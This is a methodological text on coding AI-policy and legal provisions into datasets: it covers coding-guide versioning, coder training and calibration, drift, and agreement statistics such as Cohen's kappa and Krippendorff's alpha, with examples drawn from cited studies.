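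Each record should include the version of the guide used when it was last checked. In a common numbering scheme, the first number goes up when a change could alter existing codes, and the second goes up when it couldn't. A clarification to version 3.1 produces 3.2, and a new exclusion then produces 4.0. A change log lists the date, the old and new rules, the case that prompted the change and the records that coders revisited. One person should control the master copy, because coders who work from private copies will soon be using different rules.

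Schwab and colleagues revised their coding guide through fourteen major versions in response to coding decisions and scope questions, reaching version 14.5 by the time they published. Frequent revision is a good sign because it means the team wrote its decisions down, but many early records may have been started under rules that later changed.

The paper doesn't say whether the team went back and recoded them. It states that version 14.5 governs the dataset and that the team documented the revision history, which could mean that coders brought every record up to date or only that 14.5 was the last version in use. The published list of data-quality fields has no entry for the guide version, and the list of files in the public deposit includes neither the guide nor its history. The database's automatic structure checks could catch a record that still used a deleted value, but not one whose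 value had kept its name and changed its meaning.

The team could settle the question with little effort by recoding a random sample of records from the first weeks under version 14.5, without looking at the old values, and publishing how many changed. Outside researchers could do the same, but the provision records are available only on request.

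## Training coders, assigning countries and holding calibration checkpoints

Even with a shared coding guide, one coder may accept "shall endeavour to report" as a duty while another doesn't. Training reveals such differences while they are still easy to fix. How a project divides the countries among its coders determines whether it can detect those that remain.

### From pilot to final check

A pilot works best on texts that differ as much as possible, because coders would mostly agree on similar statutes and the team would learn very little. For compute-reporting rules, the set might include the EU AI Act with the Commission's guidelines, California's SB 53, a bill, a regulator's recommendation to banks, a decree in translation, and a law with no relevant provision, so that coders practice recording an absence.

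The work then runs in this order:

1. Each coder codes the pilot texts alone and hands in the codes before seeing anyone else's.
2. The team compares the codes field by field and finds the cause of each difference.
3. Whoever keeps the guide rewrites the rules that caused trouble.
4. The coders try the new rules on fresh texts, and return to step 2 if they still disagree.
5. The team freezes the guide. From then on, rules change only at checkpoints and with a new version number.
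6. Main coding starts. It includes the pilot texts, which coders code again under the frozen guide. At each calibration checkpoint, everyone codes the same few passages before continuing.
7. After the last country, someone who hasn't seen the codes recodes a sample, including some confirmed absences.

Step 4 is necessary even when a team is short of time, because coders who have argued about SB 53 for an hour will agree on it the next day even if the rule they wrote doesn't help them code any other law.

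The Center for Public Health Law Research at Temple University, which trains people to turn laws into data, gives figures for a similar sequence. Two coders code everything until they diverge on less than 5 percent, then a supervisor has 20 percent of the work coded twice. Near the end, a "naïve" coder codes 20 percent of the records. The center's *Module 6* also covers repeating part of the background research, which is a good idea because coders also differ in which texts they find.

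The 5 percent rule suits fields with common values, but it can pass a coder who misses every instance of a rare one. Suppose 100 provisions include four compute-reporting duties, and one coder finds all four while another finds none. They disagree on only 4 percent of the provisions, so they pass. The team should apply the rule to each field separately and treat any missed compute-reporting duty as a failure, whatever the percentage.

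### What to record, and when to stop

In a project of 20 countries, a checkpoint after every fourth or fifth country is reasonable. At each checkpoint, the team records the date, the version of the guide, the passages coded, and every coder's original code with the quotation supporting it. For each difference between coders, the team also records the cause, the decision, who made it, and which earlier records need revisiting. The team keeps the original codes in the dataset beside the final ones so that anyone can later calculate how often the coders agreed.

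The adjudicator, who settles the final code, should preferably be someone who didn't code the passage. If the team is too small for that, a written reason for the final code matters more.

Some results call for a correction and others should stop the work:

| Result at the checkpoint | Response |
|---|---|
| One coder missed a passage that the others found | That coder rechecks their own records for the field; the others continue |
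| Coders quote the same passage but give it different values | Everyone stops coding that field until the guide has a rule |
| The same disagreement returns after the team wrote a rule for it | Everyone stops coding that field; the team splits the question or drops it |
| One coder is steadily stricter or more lenient than the rest | That coder stops, finds the rule they have been applying, and recodes the affected records |
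| Coders used different versions of a law or of the guide | All coding stops until everyone has the same texts |

If coders still can't agree on a field after two attempts at writing a rule for it, the text may not contain the answer, and dropping the field is sometimes the right choice.

### A small pilot in Australia

In *Mapping the Authorized Boundary*, Poudyal (2026) used the public rules of 20 Australian universities to classify 15 invented cases of students using AI, such as a student who keeps one AI-drafted paragraph and discloses it. Each of the 300 classifications fell into one of five categories: clearly permitted, permitted with conditions, potential policy breach, clearly prohibited, or indeterminate.

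Pilots typically expose narrow problems that are hard to foresee. A pilot on three universities led Poudyal to clarify four coding rules. Coders could use "indeterminate" when a policy rule's scope was ambiguous. They had to record conflicts between policies in a separate field. General rules against fabrication applied to the case of invented references, even if they didn't mention AI. Coders also had to check the source page for every quotation that decided a code.

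Poudyal then did the main coding with help from an AI agent. An automatic rule flagged 201 of the 300 rows for review, and Poudyal reviewed them all in one day, or about two and a half minutes per row if the day was eight hours long. There is no log of changes to individual rows, so the number of codes corrected in the review is unknown.

A second person then coded 75 rows, a quarter of the total, without AI and without seeing the first set of codes. The two sets of codes matched on 43 of the 75 rows, or 57 percent (a kappa of 0.395, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On the narrower question of whether the student had met any disclosure requirement, they matched on 88 percent.

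Most of the 32 disagreements fell at two boundaries between codes. In 11, Poudyal had coded a potential breach and the second coder a clear prohibition. In 10, Poudyal had coded the rules as indeterminate and the second coder had found conditional permission. The second coder gave the firmer answer in 23 of the 32 and the less firm one in only 8, a pattern the percentage agreement doesn't show. This looks more like a coder effect than random slips, and the second coder apparently needed less text before calling a rule clear.

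Poudyal left the 300 codes unchanged because correcting a quarter of them would have mixed two standards in one dataset. That reasoning was sound, but it would have been better to settle both boundaries and recode every row near them. By then, however, that would have meant reopening most of the dataset. If the second coder had joined at the pilot, resolving the same disagreements would have taken an afternoon.

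### When each country has one coder

Suppose one researcher codes four countries and finds hardly any binding duties in them. Those governments may prefer soft rules, or the researcher may call a duty binding only if the law states a penalty. If nobody else has coded those countries, and the researcher has coded no others, readers can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

Schwab and colleagues gave each jurisdiction a single researcher, who searched in English or in a language they knew at upper-intermediate level or better. This approach has several advantages. A coder who reads the original won't be misled by a mistranslated "should". Someone who has spent weeks on one country also learns where its ministries publish decrees and which laws amend which. The approach also takes less work, since each text needs only one reader.

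The team also had a second researcher, who could help resolve searches marked "coverage uncertain" and had to validate any translated record marked as low-confidence, though no record had that mark at publication. Both checks happen only when someone has doubts, so they miss errors a coder is confident about. Outside experts reviewed the findings for each country, and for Canada, Chile and Japan they did so in interviews. But an expert on Chile can only check the account of Chile, not whether its coder used "enforceable" in the same sense as a colleague did for Japan.

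The Global Index on Responsible AI applies the same approach on a much larger scale, covering 135 countries and jurisdictions. Its in-country researchers work from sources in national languages and fill in a questionnaire in English. In *Global Index on Responsible AI*, Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) value these researchers' knowledge of local legal systems, policy processes and civil society. The network has just over 160 members, including reviewers and coordinators, or little more than one person per country on average.

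Legal knowledge is a separate qualification from language skill. A fluent reader without legal training may not know that a definition in one act controls a duty in another. Ovádek, Schroeder and Zglinski (2025), in *Where law meets data*, want legal researchers to use expert coding more, partly because lawyers fear that quantitative work is displacing their expertise. But lawyers may read foreign texts as if they belonged to their own legal system. A mixed team helps if its members code some of the same texts.

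### Twenty countries and five coders

A project with 20 countries and five coders can fix most of this without having every coder code every country. All five code the same five countries, and each codes three more alone. That makes 40 codings, 25 shared and 15 single, compared with 20 if one coder handled each country and 100 if all five coded every country.

The table shows invented scores for how clearly each country's law states its duties, from 1 (very vague) to 5 (very clear).

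| | Coder A | Coder B | Coder C | Coder D | Coder E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared country 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Shared country 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Shared country 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Shared country 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Shared country 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| **Average, shared countries** | **3.6** | **3.6** | **3.6** | **3.6** | **2.6** |
| Average, three own countries | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 |

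Coder E scored the shared countries a full point lower than everyone else did, using identical texts. Adding that point back raises the average for E's own three countries from 2.3 to 3.3, in the middle of the range. Without this correction, the last row would make those countries' laws seem the vaguest in the study.

With as much random variation as in this table, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.3 of a point, so a coder effect of a third of a point could not be distinguished from chance. The correction also assumes that coder E is equally strict with every text and that the scale always leaves room for E to score lower than the others. When E gives a law a 1, the others might have given it a 2 or also a 1.

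For most legal fields, adding a point to E's scores should be the last resort. The team should first read E's quotations next to the others', find out which rule E has been applying, and have E recode the three countries. Readers can then check the corrected code against a quoted passage, which they can't do with a score of "2 plus 1". Adding a point is impossible in fields whose values have no order, such as the kind of duty, so there the team has to look at which values each coder confuses.

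The team could instead use the same 40 codings to have two people code every country. Five people form ten pairs, and each pair takes two countries, so each person still codes eight. If each coder's effect is to add a constant to every score, this plan measures the difference between any two coders just as precisely as the first. A second coder can also catch slips in all 20 countries, whereas the first plan leaves 15 with only one coder. However, two team members must be able to read each country's texts, while the first plan requires common languages for only five countries.

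At least one of those five shared countries should be one whose documents most coders read in translation. If all five are English-speaking, the team learns nothing about how its coders handle translations.

### The layers of review in the Global Index

The Global Index covers 135 countries in dozens of languages. Shared coding is hardly possible on this scale, so the index relies on review instead. The country researcher finds the evidence, answers the questionnaire, justifies each coding decision and archives the sources. A country coordinator or regional supervisor checks that the answers are complete and supported. A global reviewer then independently assesses the coding decisions and the evidence, and may send the questionnaire back several times. Finally, a central data quality team compares answers across countries and themes.

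All the layers share a Knowledge Forum and an audit trail. Researchers and reviewers send questions about method to the forum and get authoritative answers, so everyone can use the same rule. For example, a researcher in one country might ask whether a draft strategy counts. In the 2026 edition it can, if there is evidence that work on it continued during the study period. The audit trail records every comment, revision, approval and request for correction.

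Each layer of review catches a different kind of mistake. A coordinator who knows the country will notice a missing decree, and the central team can notice that two researchers gave similar laws different codes. But in the process that Adeleke and colleagues describe, no second person codes a country from scratch. Reviewers start from the researcher's answer, and people are more likely to accept an answer they are checking than to reach it on their own. A strict regional supervisor may also make a whole region look weak.

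To see how serious this is, the team could use the audit trail to count how many answers each reviewer sends back and how many of those then change. If one reviewer returns 30 percent of answers and another returns 3 percent, either their countries or their standards differ. Having the two swap a few questionnaires, with the earlier comments removed, would help to tell which.

### Overlapping experts and invented cases

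Political scientists have worked for longer on the problem of raters applying the same scale differently. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts to rate countries on matters such as freedom from political killings, which is scored from 0 for systematic killings to 4 for none. Two experts who know the same facts may still choose different ratings, such as "somewhat respected" and "mostly respected".

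V-Dem aims for at least five experts per question and country, of whom three should be nationals or permanent residents. This guards against a Western or Northern bias, but it creates a problem because different countries then have different coders. To link the countries, about 600 experts, or 12 percent of the total, rate more than one country, with an average of 2.5 each. Another link came from 350 experts who each rated several countries for a single date in 2012.

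Few experts know several countries well, so V-Dem also uses anchoring vignettes. These are short descriptions of invented countries, without names or years, that any expert can rate. Because all the experts get the same facts, differences in their ratings come largely from how they use the scale. The designers write each vignette to fall near the border between two levels, where ratings reveal the most about an expert's standards, and replace vignettes that experts rank inconsistently.

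Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, describe how the project combines the ratings. The model assumes that every country has a true level on a continuous scale, and that each expert sees it with some error:

perceived level = true level + error

Each expert also has their own borders between categories and chooses the category that contains the level they perceive. Suppose a country's true level is 0.6 and the error has a typical size of 0.5. A lenient expert whose border between categories 2 and 3 is at 0.4 will give a 3 or higher about 66 percent of the time, while a strict expert whose border is at 0.8 will do so about 34 percent of the time.

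The model uses the ratings to estimate each country's true level, where each expert sets the borders between rating categories, and the size of each expert's errors. If an expert rates shared cases lower than others do, the model estimates that the expert's borders are stricter, so those low ratings reduce a country's estimate less than they otherwise would. The model gives more weight to experts with smaller errors. It produces an estimate for each country with a range of uncertainty.

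The adjustment depends on several assumptions:

- Experts are right on average once the model has allowed for their borders. If all five share the same misconception about a country, the model can't detect it.
- An expert uses the same borders for every country. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false.
- Borders differ less among experts on one country than between experts on different countries, and neither difference is very large.
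- Where few experts or vignettes link a country to the rest, the model starts from the experts' average rating, as though they all used the scale alike. It then has little information with which to correct a coder effect.

Having coders share some countries matters most in a small project, because no statistical model can supply comparisons that the coders never made. With five coders, a table of the codes they gave to shared countries will usually be more informative than a model that estimates each coder's borders between categories separately.

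Vignettes are easier to borrow. A project could write a dozen invented provisions, such as: "The Agency should ask providers to report serious faults. A provider that ignores such a request is liable to a fine." Coders who look only at "should" will call this a recommendation and miss the duty that begins when the Agency asks. All coders can work on the same vignettes, whatever languages they know, and a country's reputation can't sway them. But a two-sentence vignette doesn't test whether coders would find the second sentence in a real law, where it often appears forty pages after the first.

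Calibration checkpoints should draw their passages from several laws, because legal coders form one view of a statute and apply it throughout. Twenty matching codes from one law are therefore closer to one agreement than to twenty. V-Dem's experts likewise often judge a whole period at once, so Pemstein and colleagues treat years in which no expert changes a rating as one observation. Otherwise, decades of identical ratings for a stable democracy would make the experts look very reliable.

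Legal coding also has an advantage over V-Dem's expert coding: legal coders can quote the passage they relied on, so the team can often resolve a disagreement instead of averaging the scores. Maerz, a political scientist at the University of Melbourne, points out that V-Dem's experts give scores without recording the facts behind them, and proposes that language models supply referenced background for the experts to verify.

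### Discussion and deference

V-Dem's experts work independently, and there is a serious argument for keeping it that way. When coders discuss their differences, a student may defer to a professor, or an economist to a lawyer, so part of the increase in agreement may reflect rank. Independent mistakes also tend to cancel out when a project combines several ratings, while a mistake that one persuasive coder has passed to everyone stays in the combined rating.

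Teams coding legal texts need to discuss their disagreements. If one coder has overlooked an article, the team should correct the code, and an average of "yes" and "no" is meaningless. Discussion should be used to improve the guide, but it shouldn't influence the measure of agreement. Coders submit their codes before the meeting and can't alter the originals. The most junior person speaks first, and everyone argues from a quoted passage. The meeting ends with a written general rule. The coders then apply it alone to texts they haven't discussed, and the team counts only their agreement on those texts.

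The checkpoint records can also show whether a coder is deferring to others. If one coder has given way in 18 of 20 disagreements, that coder may be badly trained or have stopped arguing. To help tell which, someone should read a few of those disagreements without knowing who took which side.

Even on fresh texts, coders may agree because they have learned to predict what the professor would say. A naïve coder who has only the written guide can't do that, and so is a good choice for the final check. If the team's coders agree with each other but the naïve coder's codes differ from theirs, the team is probably following rules it never wrote down.

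### Drift

Coders' standards also change over time. After a month with the EU AI Act, a coder may find other laws vague by comparison, and a tired coder may stop looking for exceptions. If coders finish one country before starting the next, this drift in standards will look like a difference between the countries.

Pemstein and colleagues found shifts of this kind between groups of experts. Historians who rated countries before 1900 also rated the years up to 1920, which other experts had already rated. Many of the historians gave those years higher scores than the other experts did, probably because they were comparing them with a harsher century. V-Dem had a similar worry about newer recruits, who at first rated only the years from 2005. It now asks them to rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 as well, and their scores for recent years have moved closer to those of long-serving experts.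 Since version 13 of its dataset, V-Dem has also compared each expert's newest ratings with predictions based on that expert's earlier habits and the other experts' ratings.

A small project can do much the same by hand. Coders take their countries in random order so that drift isn't concentrated in one region. At every checkpoint, the coordinator mixes in a few passages from the first weeks, without the old codes. A coder who now gives them different values under the same version of the guide has drifted, and their records since the last consistent checkpoint need another look. A replacement coder starts with the shared countries, so the coordinator can compare their standards with everyone else's before they code a new country.

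Recoding old passages is especially useful for detecting drift by the whole team. Five coders who meet every fortnight may all become stricter together while still agreeing with each other as much as before.

When a coder changes an old code, the log should state whether the law changed or the coder reconsidered. V-Dem lets experts revise their past ratings when they learn something new, which is one reason its *Download the data* page warns against comparing index values from different releases. A legal dataset has the same problem if a coder changes South Korea's 2026 code in 2027. Without an explanation in the log, a reader who compares the two editions may mistake the coder's revision for a legal reform.

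## Measuring agreement between coders

When two people have coded the same provisions independently, the simplest measure of reliability is percentage agreement, the share of provisions to which both gave the same code. It is easy to understand, but it can be high even when the coders disagree about most of the provisions that matter. For example, if only a few of 50 provisions are compute-reporting rules, two coders can agree on most of the 50 because both recognize that the others are not, even if they disagree about most of the few that are.

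| Compute-reporting rule? | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Coder A: no | 3 | 40 | 43 |
| Total | 7 | 43 | 50 |

The coders agree on 44 of the 50 provisions, or 88 percent. They then code whether the wording of each provision is mandatory, as it is in about half of them.

| Mandatory wording? | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
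| Coder A: yes | 22 | 3 | 25 |
| Coder A: no | 3 | 22 | 25 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 50 |

Agreement is again 88 percent, but the codes for mandatory wording are much more useful than those for compute-reporting rules. Each coder found 25 provisions with mandatory wording and seven compute-reporting rules. They identified the same provisions in 22 of the 25 cases for mandatory wording, but in only four of the seven for compute reporting.

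### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, compares the observed agreement with the agreement that the coders would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each coder assigned the same number of "yes" and "no" codes at random. For compute reporting, each coder answers "yes" for 14 percent of provisions and "no" for 86 percent. By chance, both would say "yes" to 0.14 × 0.14, or 2 percent, of provisions and "no" to 0.86 × 0.86, or 74 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 76 percent, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) = 0.50. For mandatory wording, chance agreement is only 50 percent, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.76.

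Kappa also reveals the problem in the earlier example, where one coder missed all four compute-reporting duties in 100 provisions. The coders agreed on 96 percent of the provisions, but kappa is 0. If neither coder finds any such duties, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. The project should then report that the sample contained no instances, since the coders haven't shown that they can recognise one.

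### Low kappa for rare features

Some researchers see the low values for rare features as a flaw in kappa. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study that coded AI incidents, reports kappas of 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 for its three coding decisions. It argues that kappa understates agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they did in this study with "no stop", because chance agreement is then high. It recommends reading kappa together with percentage agreement.

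A low kappa can reflect how rare a type of provision is, as well as how accurately the coders work. Suppose two coders, working independently, each recognise 90 percent of the real compute-reporting rules and wrongly mark 5 percent of the other provisions. If half of all provisions are compute-reporting rules, the coders will agree on about 86 percent of provisions and kappa will be about 0.72. If only one in 20 is, agreement will rise to about 90 percent, but kappa will fall to about 0.41.

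The coders are equally skilled whether the rules are rare or common, so kappa is a poor way to compare coders who worked on different features or countries. But their codes really are worse when the rules are rare. About half of each coder's "yes" codes are wrong when the rules are rare, compared with one in 19 when they are common, which matters to anyone counting the countries with compute reporting.

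One proposed repair sets chance agreement at 50 percent for every yes/no question. It gives 0.76 for both of the tables above, which only restates the 88 percent. It is more informative to publish agreement separately for each answer:

agreement on "yes" = 2 × joint "yes" codes / (coder A's "yes" codes + coder B's "yes" codes)

For compute reporting, agreement on "yes" is 8/14, or 57 percent, while agreement on "no" is 80/86, or 93 percent. For mandatory wording, both figures are 88 percent. The low agreement on "yes" for compute reporting shows that the coders have trouble recognising these rules. The project can also publish the two-by-two table, which takes hardly any more space.

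### Ordered scales, several coders and missing codes

| Situation | Statistic |
|---|---|
| Two coders, values without an order, no missing codes | Cohen's kappa |
| Two coders, ordered values, no missing codes | Weighted kappa |
| Three or more coders, values without an order, no missing codes | Fleiss' kappa |
| Any number of coders, any kind of scale, some codes missing | Krippendorff's alpha |

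Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. If coders grade how clearly 50 laws are drafted, from 1 (vague) to 3 (clear), a 1 against a 3 is worse than a 1 against a 2. Weighted kappa allows for this:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / weighted disagreement expected by chance)

Weighted kappa often weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two grades, so a one-grade difference counts as 1 and a two-grade difference as 4. Suppose each coder gives 15 laws a 1, 20 laws a 2 and 15 laws a 3, and they agree on 40 of the 50. Ordinary kappa is 0.70 regardless of how far apart the coders are on the other ten. The weighted disagreement expected by chance is 1.2 per law. If all ten disagreements are one grade apart, the observed weighted disagreement is 0.2 per law and weighted kappa is 0.83. If all ten are two grades apart, the observed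 weighted disagreement is 0.8 per law and weighted kappa is 0.33. Using the distance itself instead of its square would give weighted kappas of 0.76 and 0.52, so a published weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the weights are published too.

Weighted kappa also requires the values to have a real order. "Not specified", for example, doesn't fall between "should" and "must". Poudyal used ordinary kappa for the Australian universities because "indeterminate" isn't a degree of severity.

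Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more coders by averaging agreement over all pairs. It needs the same number of codes for every item. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) used three language models to code students' answers and left one of 756 items out of the calculation because one model's output kept failing. Losing one item does no harm, but a project would lose most of its data if each coder read only some of the countries.

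Krippendorff's alpha avoids this problem because it works with pairs of codes, whoever gave them:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

In the compute-reporting table, the two coders assigned 100 codes, 14 "yes" and 86 "no". They disagreed on 6 of 50 provisions, so observed disagreement is 0.12. Expected disagreement is the probability that two codes drawn at random from the 100 differ, which is 2 × 14 × 86 / (100 × 99), or 0.243. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.12/0.243 = 0.51, almost the same as kappa. Alpha excludes a provision with only one code, because there is no second code to compare it with, but includes one that only three of five coders have coded. For ordered scales, alpha gives more weight to disagreements between distant ranks, as weighted kappa does.

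This makes alpha the natural choice when different pairs of coders take different countries, but it doesn't show which coder differs from the rest. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), legal experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely excerpts were to comply with articles of the EU AI Act, and alpha was 0.651. Much of the variation came from two experts, one who scored low (bias −0.917) and one who scored high (+0.600). Without them, alpha was 0.786. Recalculating alpha without each coder in turn is a good way to find coders like these, but the higher value describes the published data only if the project also removes or recodes their scores.

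### Finding a provision and classifying it

Coders first have to find a provision and then classify it. A study can report high agreement on classification even if its coders found different provisions.

Suppose two coders each extract 30 provisions from the same law, and 20 provisions appear on both lists. They give 18 of those 20 the same code for legal force. The team could truthfully report 90 percent agreement, although the coders extracted 40 different provisions between them and only half appear on both lists. The 20 provisions that only one coder found never enter the calculation, because there is no second code to compare.

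Kappa is awkward for measuring how well coders find provisions, because it depends on how many passages neither coder marked, which depends on how the team divides the text. Suppose each coder marks 30 provisions in a law, and 20 of them are the same. If the law has 100 sections and each provision fills one, kappa is 0.52. If the team divides the same law into 1,000 sentences and each provision fills one sentence, kappa rises to 0.66, although the coders have done nothing differently. The formula for agreement on "yes" is simpler and ignores the passages that neither coder marked. It gives 2 × 20 / (30 + 30), or 67 percent, in both cases.

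Classifying passages can also be harder than finding them. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) turned five policy documents into 427 rules and reported agreement separately for each task. Kappa was 0.83 for marking the passages and 0.76 for deciding whether a rule was testable, but only 0.64 for the type of hazard, and alpha was 0.63 for the actors covered. Reporting only the 0.83 would have led readers to trust the hazard codes too much.

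*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) isn't about policy, but it shows how few cases can remain for the second step. Two language models looked for strong claims about identity in posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The second model confirmed 19 of 50 posts that the first had flagged. The study could calculate agreement on the type of claim only for those 19, which both models had already judged to contain a strong claim. It also reports the low confirmation rate, so readers can take it into account when interpreting the kappas for type.

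### How many provisions to code twice

An agreement figure from a sample is an estimate. For a simple random sample, the 95 percent margin of error of a percentage is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the agreement and n the number of provisions. With 88 percent agreement on 50 provisions, the margin is about 9 points either way, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 97 percent. On 118 provisions the margin is about 6 points. That number is a fifth of the 587 records in the middle-powers dataset of Schwab and colleagues, and a fifth is a common share to code twice. Getting the margin down to 3 points would take about 450 provisions.

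Kappa is less precise, especially for rare features. With only 50 provisions in the sample, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.16 to 0.85 for the compute-reporting kappa of 0.50, and about 0.58 to 0.94 for the mandatory-wording kappa of 0.76. The intervals overlap, so the gap of 0.26 between the two fields may be partly due to chance.

These margins are too narrow if the provisions come from only a few laws, since codes from the same law aren't independent. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of provisions from each law and r measures how alike they are. With ten provisions from each of five laws and an r of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8. The 50 provisions are as informative as about 18 independent ones, and the margin grows from 9 points to 15. Two provisions from each of 25 laws would take longer to code but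 be more informative.

### Sampling by country, language and criterion

A simple random sample of a fifth of a dataset can include too few of the cases where coders are most likely to disagree. In Schwab and colleagues' dataset, it would contain about 20 of the 98 records coded from translated text, five of the 27 provisions on reporting incidents, and one or two of Israel's eight provisions. The last two counts are too small to estimate agreement within either group.

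A better plan is to divide the records into groups before drawing the sample. The team might take at least four records from every country, at least 40 from translated texts, and every record of a rare feature such as a compute-reporting duty. One record can count towards several of these minimums. Someone other than the original coder draws the records at random within each group, because coders tend to pick the ones they are sure about. The sample leaves out passages the team discussed at a calibration checkpoint.

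The sample also has to include confirmed absences, and the second coder has to search the texts again without knowing what the original coder found. A check of only a few absences is weak evidence that the original coder missed little. In the Moltbook study, the second model found no new claims in 50 posts that the first had not flagged, but the true rate of missed claims in such posts could still be nearly 6 percent. The first model had flagged only 5.7 percent of all posts, so it could have missed almost as many claims as it flagged.

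When a sample deliberately overrepresents rare cases, its raw agreement describes the sample but not the whole dataset, and a reader who confuses the two will badly misjudge the data. To estimate agreement across the dataset, the team has to weight each record by the number of records it represents. In the Moltbook sample, half of the posts were flagged, and the two models agreed on roughly 70 percent. Weighted to the real share of flagged posts, agreement would be about 96 percent.

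Even a correctly weighted total can hide low agreement on translated texts. Suppose the coders agree on 104 of 118 records, or 88 percent. They may have agreed on 91 of 98 records from texts in their own languages (93 percent) but only 13 of 20 from translated texts (65 percent). The codes for countries whose laws the team read in translation would then be much less reliable than the 88 percent suggests.

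Agreement between coders can vary by category. *RegDivergence-101* (2026) compares life-science rules across jurisdictions and classifies each pair as agreeing, diverging, or having one rule that is silent. Two people coded all 101 pairs and reached 90 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.85. Kappa was 0.98 for silence but only about 0.8 for agreement and divergence. For a study of where rules contradict each other, the figure for divergence matters more than the overall figure.

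### Cut-offs

Two sets of cut-offs are common. In 1977 the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch labelled kappas up to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and above 0.80 "almost perfect". They called the divisions arbitrary. Klaus Krippendorff, in his textbook on content analysis, recommends relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.800 and drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.800.

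Landis and Koch's scale and Krippendorff's can give conflicting results. *AIReg-Bench*'s alpha of 0.651 would be "substantial" on the first but too low even for tentative conclusions on the second. The paper describes the agreement as moderate and too low for strong conclusions, which seems right for a measure of legal compliance. Researchers also misapply the labels. *RegDivergence-101* describes its kappa of 0.85 as "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, where it is actually "almost perfect".

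A team can also move its result across a cut-off without coding any better. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026), a study of emotional-support conversations, compared four sets of language-model labels for the same 40 items. The average kappa was 0.631 with ten categories and 0.716 after the researchers merged them into three, without relabelling any items. A project with a cut-off of 0.7 would have rejected the detailed labels and accepted the merged ones. Merging is reasonable if the three categories answer the research question, but not if the team does it to pass the cut-off. The choice of coders also mattered, since kappa for the ten categories ranged from 0.547 to 0.751 between pairs of label sets.

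*Computable Gap Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Governance in Children's Centres* (Meng, 2026) proposes a stricter test in which the lower end of the confidence interval must also clear the minimum. This stops a team from passing by luck with a small sample. With a minimum of 0.67, the kappa of 0.76 for mandatory wording would fail, because its interval starts at 0.58. The team would need about 200 provisions with the same pattern of codes to pass.

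But a high alpha isn't enough if the coders aren't independent. Meng's own alphas range from 0.93 to 1.0 across five scores on 353 sentences from a UNICEF guide. The three "coders" were rule-based programs with strict, moderate and loose thresholds, so their agreement mainly shows that changing the thresholds made little difference.

The one real use of a cut-off is to stop a team from deciding after the fact that its result was good enough. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) set a floor of 0.67 for alpha before it compared two language models' codes, and its three criteria scored 0.921, 0.958 and 0.760. A policy project can set a floor for each field according to how the field will be used. A moderate kappa may be enough for a general theme that helps readers browse. If the project will report in a headline that three countries require compute reporting, the team should double-code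 every possible case, however high the coefficient.

### What AI policy studies publish

*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) reports more about its coding than most studies do. It examines how well the parts of national AI strategies fit together. Two trained researchers independently coded every document. They first recorded which of 12 objectives, eight foresight methods (such as expert panels) and ten policy instruments each strategy contained. They then scored how explicitly the text connected each pair of these components, from 1 if the two merely appeared in the same document to 3 if the text explicitly linked them.

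Cohen's kappa was 0.78 for identifying components, and weighted kappa was 0.72 for the strength of the links. Both scores measure agreement before the coders discussed their differences and sent hard cases to a third researcher. Coding everything twice and reporting the two stages separately is better practice than in most projects.

The sample size is less clear. The abstract says "15-20" strategies, but the table of countries lists 20, from Canada's (March 2017) to the United Kingdom's (September 2021). The researchers chose strategies to cover different regions, styles of government and levels of resources. They preferred documents available in English or a major European language and used official or professional translations for the rest. If both coders read the same translation, a mistranslated word would give them the same wrong code and raise their agreement.

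The single kappa for components is also hard to interpret, because some components are in nearly every strategy and others are rare. Economic competitiveness appears in 95 percent of strategies and cross-impact analysis, a foresight method, in 20 percent. If two coders knew these percentages and assigned codes at random to match them, without reading the documents, their expected kappa would be 0 for each component separately. It would be 0.58 if the two components were pooled in one calculation, because both coders would know that one is common and the other rare. Azin and Zandhessami's kappa of 0.78 is well above that, but if it pools all 30 components, part of it may reflect this effect. A kappa for each component would show how much.

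The 0.72 may overstate how well the coders agreed on links between components, because the calculation may include pairs that needed no judgement about links. Each strategy has 296 possible pairs. The researchers describe a three-point scale for scoring them, but also say that a pair scores 0 if either component was missing in the first stage. Calculating agreement only for pairs in which both coders had found both components would show whether agreement on the links themselves is lower.

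Both of Azin and Zandhessami's figures meet the cut-off of 0.7 that they use. Their account of reliability omits confidence intervals, the weights for the weighted kappa and figures by country. With only 20 strategies, the confidence interval for a value of 0.72 could easily extend below 0.7. Poudyal reports a much lower kappa, 0.395, but includes its interval, which runs from 0.244 to 0.539. Even a kappa at the upper end would mean that the two coders often differed.

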